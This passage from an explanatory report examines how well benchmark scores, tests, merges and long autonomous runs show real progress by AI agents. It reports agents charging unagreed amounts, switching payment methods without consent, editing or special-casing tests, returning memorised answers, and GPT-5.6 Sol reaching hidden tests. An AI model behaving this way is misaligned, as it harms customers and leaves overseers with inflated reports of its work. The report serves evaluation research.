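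Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each retail and airline task in τ-bench, which compares the final database with a goal state. GPT-5 then judged whether each run met six further conditions: the agent had to follow the company's policy, describe the policy and report data accurately, take the actions it claimed to take, respect the user's wishes, and answer the user's questions.

| Model and domain | Benchmark success | Success that met all six conditions | Share of successes that were corrupt |
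|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by the benchmark's score but did worse under the stricter standard.

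Some of the faults were serious. In one airline run, Mistral-Large-3 quoted $69 for a cabin upgrade, the customer agreed, and the agent charged $209. The final database matched the goal state because it contained the right upgrade and payment method, and the benchmark did not check what the customer had agreed to. In another run, the customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to put a refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, so the agent used a gift card without asking. The gift card happened to be the payment method in the goal state.

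A run can pass because the agent failed to act. Mistral-Large-3 promised to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation, but the conversation ended before it could cancel it. The run passed because the goal was an unchanged database.

Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. This supports the judge's positive findings, but it doesn't show how many faulty runs the judge missed. The rates also don't measure how often serious harm occurred, because a misquoted baggage allowance counts as much as an unauthorised charge. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

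Some of the faults came from the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry it out. In one of these runs, GPT-5 had correctly refused several requests and offered the customer a legitimate new booking. If it had made the booking, the database comparison would have marked the run as a failure.

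### Linking claims to evidence

To find such faults, a reviewer can link each claim in the agent's messages to the record that should support it. FaithDetector does this when it returns excerpts from the trace with each verdict. Cao and colleagues compare statements about data with earlier tool results, statements about rules with the written policy, and claimed actions with tool calls. For the June refund, the links might look like this:

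| Agent's claim | Linked evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Our policy covers this fault." | the relevant policy clause | whether the lamp really has that fault |
| "You paid €40 for the lamp." | the result of the order lookup | whether the agent looked up the right order |
| "I have refunded €40." | the tool call, request identifier and ledger entry | whether a second refund exists, or the bank will return the money |

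A link shows only that a claim agrees with a record, and the record itself may be wrong. If the only evidence for the refund is the tool call and a reply of "refund successful", the claim will pass even if the payment service later drops the request, which is why the last row includes a ledger entry. Evidence that the agent can edit, such as a log file in its own working folder, is also weak.

Checking an agent's claims one by one will not reveal actions it never mentioned, so Cao and colleagues also look for tool calls missing from its account. This can still miss unreported effects of a reported call, such as a folder deletion that wipes a whole drive. Finding those effects requires comparing the system before and after.

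Some faults cannot be linked to any record. Cao and colleagues note that their policy checks depend on explicit rules, so the checks cannot detect breaches of unwritten expert norms. The checks also cannot detect faulty reasoning that happens to lead to the right actions and statements.

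## What do passing tests establish?

For a coding agent, the usual check on the state of the world is a test suite, a collection of tests that run the agent's code. It is easy to repeat, and its results don't depend on how anyone reads a trace. How much a pass establishes depends on exactly what ran and what the tests cover.

### What a test result asserts

An invented online shop charges €5 for shipping on orders below €50 and should charge nothing on orders of €50 or more. Customers complain that they pay for shipping on orders of exactly €50, and a developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and reports that all 12 pass.

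At most, this result shows that one version of the code, in one environment, met the conditions in those 12 tests. The environment includes the operating system, the installed libraries and any outside services the code contacts. If the tests only use orders of €20 and €80, all 12 can pass with the bug still there.

An agent's trace is usually weaker evidence than a confirmed test pass. By default it omits the test command and its output, and a missing error is weak evidence that the tests passed. A test program normally signals failure through its exit code, but agents often send its output through a second program that shortens it, and most shells then report the second program's exit code instead. Even a trace with full arguments and results may not show which version of the code was tested, because the agent's working folder can contain uncommitted edits and the agent can edit the code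 again after its last test run.

A reproducible test result includes what someone else needs to repeat it: the commit, a description of the environment, the exact command, and the outcome of every test, including skipped tests. Git, the usual system for storing commits, computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier can't later refer to different code. Many teams have a service that runs the tests on every pull request and attaches the result to the commit. This is an independent check if the agent can't alter the service or the test files. Yang and colleagues describe a case where an agent passed 225 tests, but the pull request tracked a branch the agent had not changed. An independent check would have helped, because the commit in the pull request would not have had that passing result.

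### How passes and failures mislead

The shipping task can produce a misleading result in several ways:

| Result | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading pass | wrong version | The tests pass in the working folder, but the agent commits an earlier version of the file. |
| Misleading pass | skipped test | The €50 test needs a database that isn't running, so the test program skips it and reports no failures. |
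| Misleading pass | weakened assertion | The agent changes the expected shipping cost from "€0" to "€5 or less". |
| Misleading pass | missing case | No test tries an order of exactly €50. |
| Misleading failure | flaky test | The test contacts a currency service that sometimes times out. |
| Misleading failure | over-narrow test | The test calls a function named `is_free`, which the agent's correct fix doesn't contain. |

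An operator can catch a wrong version, a skipped test or a weakened assertion by checking the commit, the list of skipped tests and the changes to the test files. A missing test case is harder to notice because the test results show no sign of it. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens SWE-bench's tests, distinguishes tests that never run the changed code from tests that run it without checking the behaviour that matters.

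Some wrong fixes pass because the tests are missing cases. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that some fixes were incorrect even though they passed all of the developers' tests. Of the fixes that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made an additional change to the program's behaviour. In the same study, running only the test files from the original pull request inflated agents' scores, since a fix can break something that only the project's other tests cover.

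A flaky test can pass when the code is broken or fail when it is correct. Suppose a real but intermittent bug makes a test fail in 70% of runs. An agent that runs the test until it passes, up to three times, will get a pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the harness keeps only the last result, the record will then show a pass with no sign of the earlier failures.

### SpecBench and the gap between visible and held-out tests

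Cases missing from the tests matter more when the agent can see the tests, because it can keep editing until those tests pass. A held-out test, which the agent can't see while it works, shows whether the code also handles cases the agent didn't tune it for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out tests to measure how much the score on visible tests can overstate the work done.

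SpecBench has 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite that exercises each feature separately. The held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification says that the program must handle such combinations, and the reference solution passes both suites. Zhao and colleagues then calculate

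gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents usually passed nearly all of the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and held-out scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the harness selected which version of the code to develop further.

The worst gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000, where a program passed every visible test but no held-out tests. Size is only a rough guide, though (R² = 0.21), and here it means lines of code, not how long the agent worked.

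One run on the C compiler task shows how a visible score can rise while the work gets worse. The agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The harness selected it over the partly working compiler because its visible score was higher, and an operator watching that score would have seen a 44-point gain.

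Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. That seems too broad, because honest but imperfect work can also produce a gap. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and each held-out test uses five features. If the errors are independent, the program passes 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the held-out tests, which is 18 points below its success rate on single features, without any gaming. In either case, an operator who relies on the visible score will overestimate how much of the work is done.

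Longer runs did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors. The agents could measure each program's speed by itself, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of complete AI models. The share of tasks in which the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

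Giving agents more visible tests that combine features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler gap by 25 points. Even a large public test suite can leave out a whole category of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, developing it against a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler now handles all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite had no tests of this kind.

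### ImpossibleBench and the conditions for cheating

A gap on SpecBench doesn't by itself show whether an agent gamed the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* so that an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written task. If the right answer to a counting problem is 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. In another variant, they kept the original test and added a second that requires a conflicting result. They instructed the agent to follow the written task and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that complies will fail, so any agent that passes has violated the written task to satisfy the tests.

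GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent contest problems. The agents edited the tests against instructions or wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. These models date from 2025, and tests rarely contradict the task so directly in ordinary work, so the rates don't show how often a normal pass is false. It is more useful to know what changed them:

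| Change | Tasks | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| stricter instructions | contest problems, GPT-5 | 92% → 1% |
| option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 54% → 9% |
| several submissions with feedback instead of one | SWE-bench, average of all models | 33% → 38% |
| hiding the tests | SWE-bench | fell to near zero |

Stricter instructions worked less well for o3, another OpenAI model, which still passed 33% of the contest problems. The option to ask for a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on GPT-5.

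Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented agents from editing them, but it didn't stop the other shortcuts. An operator can therefore let the agent use some tests for feedback and withhold others to evaluate the final result. Having a model review the run is not an adequate substitute, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

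### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Tests can also reject good work. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a project's developers fixed, and its tests come from their pull request, so a different but equally valid fix may fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. In another task, the tests cover three bugs, but the description covers only one of them.

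In an audit published in February 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests enforced particular implementation details, in 18.8% they required behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose them because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make a task hard to solve consistently, so tasks with such tests were more likely to be in the sample. About 82 of the audited tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark, and the audit doesn't establish how many of the other 362 are faulty. It was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, since those make a task easier to pass.

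A model can also pass because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, but the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter screened all of them and flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the full public set), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

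Some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The top-scoring model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only roughly 70% are sound, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Models may also pass broken tasks by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

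These faults also affect the early-failure predictors. FailFast was trained on SWE-bench Verified results, and StopLoss was evaluated on both benchmarks, so some of the runs counted as failures in those studies may have contained correct fixes.

### How the scoring rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

After finding that an agent has exploited a test, an evaluator has to decide how to score the run. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed how much that decision can matter when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

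METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. Length means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results on many tasks, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *k* determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

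METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

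| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The estimates vary partly because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. A few changed results on long tasks can therefore shift the curve substantially, and excluding the cheating runs left several long tasks with no data.

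METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This is the right rule for an operator who needs the work done, because exploiting a test doesn't help produce a working program. However, it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It also counts any undetected cheating as success.

### When a pass is good evidence of progress

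For the shipping bug, good evidence would be a test of a €50 order that fails on the old commit and passes on the new one in the same environment, while the rest of the suite still passes. The failure on the old commit shows that the test can detect the bug. Someone other than the agent should write or review the test, and a service outside the agent's control should run it from the original test files.

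During a long run, an operator can track the number of passing tests as a kind of milestone fraction, but it has the same weaknesses. An agent replacing a program's database code may break most of the tests for hours while doing necessary work. The count can also rise for the wrong reasons, as it did in the compiler run.

Held-out tests help with the second problem. The operator can save commits at intervals and run both the visible and held-out tests on each one. If the visible score climbs from 60% to 90% while the held-out score only moves from 55% to 58%, most of the apparent gain doesn't carry over to other uses of the program. This works only while the held-out results stay hidden from the agent. If the harness reports which held-out tests failed, or uses their score to choose between versions, the agent's work gradually becomes tuned to them too. The agent must also be unable to reach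 the tests themselves, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes managed to reach them.

Held-out tests are sometimes wrong. In EvilGenie, they passed some shortcut solutions and failed some legitimate attempts. They also can't cover requirements that nobody thought to test, and maintainers reject some changes that pass all existing tests.

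## What does a merged change establish?

Tests cannot show whether a project's maintainers want a change. On most software projects, someone accepts a change by merging the agent's pull request into the main code. A merge can therefore be evidence that the work is worth having, but the strength of that evidence depends on who decided to merge it and how closely they reviewed it.

### From a passing patch to a merge

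Suppose the agent's fix for the €50 shipping bug passes every test. The fix is still on a branch, a separate line of development that doesn't affect anyone else's work. When the agent opens a pull request, an automated service usually runs the tests and some style checks. Other developers can then read the change, ask for revisions and approve the result.

In the meantime, a colleague may have edited the same lines. Git can't combine the two versions, so someone has to resolve the conflict, and no earlier test result covers the resolved code. Changes can also clash without a conflict. If a colleague renamed a function and the agent's fix calls it by the old name, each change passes its tests alone but the combined program fails. Some projects therefore test the combined version before a person or an automatic rule merges it. Even after the merge, customers keep paying for shipping until the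 shop releases the new version.

An operator can confirm from the repository's records, without trusting the agent, that the code was merged into the main branch. Anything else the merge establishes depends on the review.

With strict review, a maintainer (a developer responsible for the project) reads every change and rejects any that are wrong, hard to maintain or unwanted, so a merge means that an informed person accepted the work. With light review, the approver may only glance at the title and a row of passed checks, so the merge adds little to the test result. If the agent can approve its own pull request, the merge adds no evidence to the agent's claim that the work is done. Approval by a second model is more independent, but only as reliable as that model's judgement of code.

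Pull requests by coding agents often seem to get little review. *AIDev* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 such pull requests in 116,211 GitHub repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined a subset of 33,596 from popular repositories, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) counts formal reviews for 24.2% of the same subset.

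*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found more review in the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight points lower for those with signs of AI, though this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents. Their rate was only about 50% before coding agents came into use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

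### METR's comparisons of tests and merge decisions

METR has twice measured how many test-passing changes a project would accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken their human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, without seeing those tests. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests in full and judged that none was ready to merge:

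| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four passing pull requests are a tiny sample, and both projects have high standards. METR's researchers also made the decisions themselves. In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects judge 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

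Maintainers sometimes turn away good work too, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers did not know who had written which patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR used this figure to correct the models' scores:

adjusted merge rate = share of patches that maintainers would merge / 0.68

Correcting for the human patches that maintainers rejected would raise a model's merge rate of 34% to 50%. The models' merge rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. Even with the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

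The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The 68% acceptance rate also shows that merge decisions can be noisy, since a maintainer of the same project had previously accepted every one of those patches.

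For each rejected patch, the maintainers recorded whether it failed to fix the issue, broke other code or was poorly written. These reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 produced more passing patches, but most of the additional ones had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

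METR does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and newer models may do better. The maintainers could not run the tests, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. In a small check, only 1 of 27 issues had valid patches among the failures, but OpenAI's audit suggests that faulty tests are much more common among the hardest tasks.

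### Merge rates across agents and projects

Public pull requests provide far larger samples, with real decisions by the projects concerned. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, analysed 7,156 closed pull requests from the AIDev data:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% |
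| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% |

Merge rates varied even more by type of work than by agent. Projects merged 84.0% of routine chores and 82.1% of documentation changes, but only 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements.

An agent that gets easier work will therefore have a higher merge rate. Suppose two agents are equally good, and projects merge 82% of each one's documentation changes and 66% of its features. If documentation makes up 80% of the first agent's work and 20% of the second's, their overall merge rates will be about 79% and 69%. A difference in workload can even hide that the agent with the lower overall rate does better on some kinds of task. Devin had the lowest overall rate, but projects merged 64.7% of its pull requests for writing tests, compared with 59.6% of Codex's.

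The choice of pull requests also affects the result. Pinna and colleagues kept only those that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, which excludes changes merged without such feedback. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a merge rate of 45% for Copilot instead of 68%, so the two studies must have selected or averaged the pull requests differently.

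Many failed attempts never become pull requests. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit their work under the user's account, and the user can discard poor attempts first. If a developer launches 100 attempts, submits the best 40 and gets 34 merged, the public record shows an 85% merge rate, but only 34% of the attempts produced a merged change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of 567 Claude Code pull requests, a figure this selection may have raised. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% needed no further modification, so the rest partly reflect later work by a person or an agent.

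Whether a change is merged can depend more on the project's attitude to agents than on the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fixes made as large a difference. Some of the gap may come from agents doing better work in some projects than in others, but the same fix could plausibly be merged in one project and rejected in another. Comparing merge rates is most informative when the agents do similar tasks in the same project and the count includes discarded attempts.

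### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can also use merged changes as a productivity target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2. After accounting for company-wide changes, which explain part of that rise, the study links AI use to an increase of about 1.46 times.

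The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled, which suggests that developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet such a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The number of bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, but this increase is harder to interpret because He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

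He and colleagues describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Together, these figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

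But a merge at this company meant less in 2026 than it had before:

| Type of review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume roughly tripled over the same period, so the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold. Late in the study, the company also began to merge some changes with AI review and automatic approval. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality when the standard for merging may have loosened. An operator who tracks merges over time should therefore also track how people reviewed them.

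### From commits to downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers' output further, to published releases and the use of new applications. They combined GitHub activity from more than 100,000 developers with records of AI tool use, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

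| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| lines of code changed | 17.3× |
| files changed | 3.9× |
| commits | 2.8× |
| pull requests opened | 2.5× |
| projects worked on | 1.5× |
| releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Agents that work alone can't publish releases, so they contributed nothing directly to the 30%. However, the increase also shrank from commits to releases for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised commits by 109%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

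More applications also reached the public. The number of new iPhone applications rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But in the three app stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure use, each month's new applications together drew no more downloads or ratings in their first three months than before. The share of new iPhone applications with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

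One reading is that the tools produce real software faster than people can review, test, release and adopt it. Demirer and colleagues argue that human work at these later stages limits the gains. The effect on releases also grew gradually after developers adopted the tools, as it would if finished code took time to ship. The larger pull requests and additional features at the company He and colleagues studied also fit this reading.

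Much of the increase may instead be activity rather than progress. Developers changed 17 times as many lines but made 1.3 times as many releases, and the extra applications found few users. Verbose code could explain part of the rise in lines, but not the rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new applications are poor or people haven't discovered them yet. Their data also leave out software that companies use only internally.

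The evidence supports a modest increase in real output and a much larger increase in activity. Releases, which are harder to inflate than commits, did rise. But neither study shows that the value of the software grew in proportion to the commits or pull requests, so twice as many merged changes don't necessarily mean twice as much progress.

### What happens after the merge

Later events can test a merge decision, though each one takes time and can mislead. The delays below are rough and differ between projects:

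| Evidence | Delay after the merge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| revert | hours to weeks | Developers may repair a bad change instead of undoing it. |
| follow-up fix | days to weeks | The fix may concern an older bug. |
| reported defect or outage | days to months | Nobody may have used the faulty feature yet. |
| release | days to months | A release bundles many changes, good and bad. |
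| survival of the code | months | Unused code survives because nobody touches it. |
| use by customers | months | Price, marketing and competitors also affect use. |

Reverts arrive soonest, but their share can be low just because a team is merging more changes. Suppose a team reverts 5% of its changes a month after merging them. If it merges 100 changes in May and 200 in June, it will revert five in June, only 2.5% of that month's changes. He and colleagues warn of this effect. Their measure also counts reverts without linking each one to the change it undid, so it can't show whether developers undo AI-written code more often than other code.

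Code survival measures how much of a change remains:

survival after time *t* = lines from the change still in the main code / lines the change added

If an agent added 200 lines and 150 remain after 90 days, survival is 75%. He et al. cite a study by Popescu et al. that found agent-written code was later rewritten more than human code. Rewriting may mean that the original code was poor, or that the feature was popular enough for developers to keep improving it.

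Some problems build up without any change being reverted. Pinna and colleagues describe an earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor. The gain in speed faded after two months, but warnings about code quality and complexity persisted. A team that checked only the first month would have seen the gain in speed but missed most of the problems.

### When an unmerged change is progress

Projects often decline agents' changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counts 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), of which 6,774 were merged and 4,274 were rejected.

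A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Ehsani and co-authors in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study by Abujadallah and co-authors that sorted 306 unmerged fixes into 14 reasons, some of which concerned the relevance of the fix or problems with the agent's provider. An abandoned pull request may still contain a complete, usable fix. Even a well-written duplicate contributes little if the project has already merged another fix.

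Rejected code can also shorten the remaining work. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make the test-passing pull requests mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had averaged on the issues. These are rough estimates from four pull requests, and they leave out the time needed to understand the agent's code. But they suggest that counting only merges would have missed useful work.

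However, most rejected patches are probably not near misses. In the 2026 study, METR also asked the maintainers how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. Even when METR counted patches rated 80% or higher as successes, the models' scores were only about half of their test scores.

A review can move the task forward even if the project discards all of the agent's code. Suppose the maintainer rejects the shipping fix because free shipping must not apply to overseas orders, a rule missing from the original request. The next attempt is then more likely to succeed if the operator passes the comment on to the agent.

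## What have long autonomous runs shown?

An agent can run for days before it produces anything to merge or reject, so its operator has to judge progress from other evidence until then. Four accounts from 2026 are detailed enough to compare the activity in such runs with what the agents achieved. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a compiler that agents wrote from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers.

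The first three accounts are self-reports from companies with an interest in the result. Carlini and Sumner work for Anthropic, which makes the agents they used and owns Bun, and Lin works for Cursor.

| Run | Length | Activity | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | two weeks | nearly 2,000 sessions, 100,000 lines of code | just under $20,000 |
| Browser | about a week | over 1 million lines, up to about 1,000 commits an hour | not published |
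| Bun port | 11 days | 6,502 commits, about 1 million lines added | about $165,000 |
| Research papers | six days each | hundreds of experiments and hundreds of GPU hours | under half of a $3,000 budget each |

These numbers don't reveal that the Bun port went into everyday use, or that expert reviewers rejected both research papers.

### A C compiler checked against an existing one

Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler (a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run) that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had no internet access. When an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session with an empty context, in which the agent chose what to do next.

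Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built real open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. While many tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. The compiler eventually passed 99% of most suites.

The kernel was harder because the only result was whether it worked, and that depended on a very large number of files. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again.

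If one file out of 1,024 is at fault and each build halves the number of suspect files, ten builds are enough to find it. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, so Carlini also had to search for pairs. The method gave the agents separate bugs to work on and replaced one distant goal with many small ones.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. But it relies on GCC to compile the code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

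Carlini published the code, so others could inspect it. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports on a review by Chris Lattner, who is known for the compiler projects LLVM and Clang. Lattner compared Carlini's compiler to "a competent textbook implementation" rather than an experimental research compiler. His review supports Carlini's account of the code but doesn't independently confirm Carlini's test scores.

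Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention, and he let them choose most of their tasks. But he also assigned some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, and rebuilt the tests when work stalled. Without the GCC comparison, the agents might have stayed stuck on the kernel.

### The port of Bun

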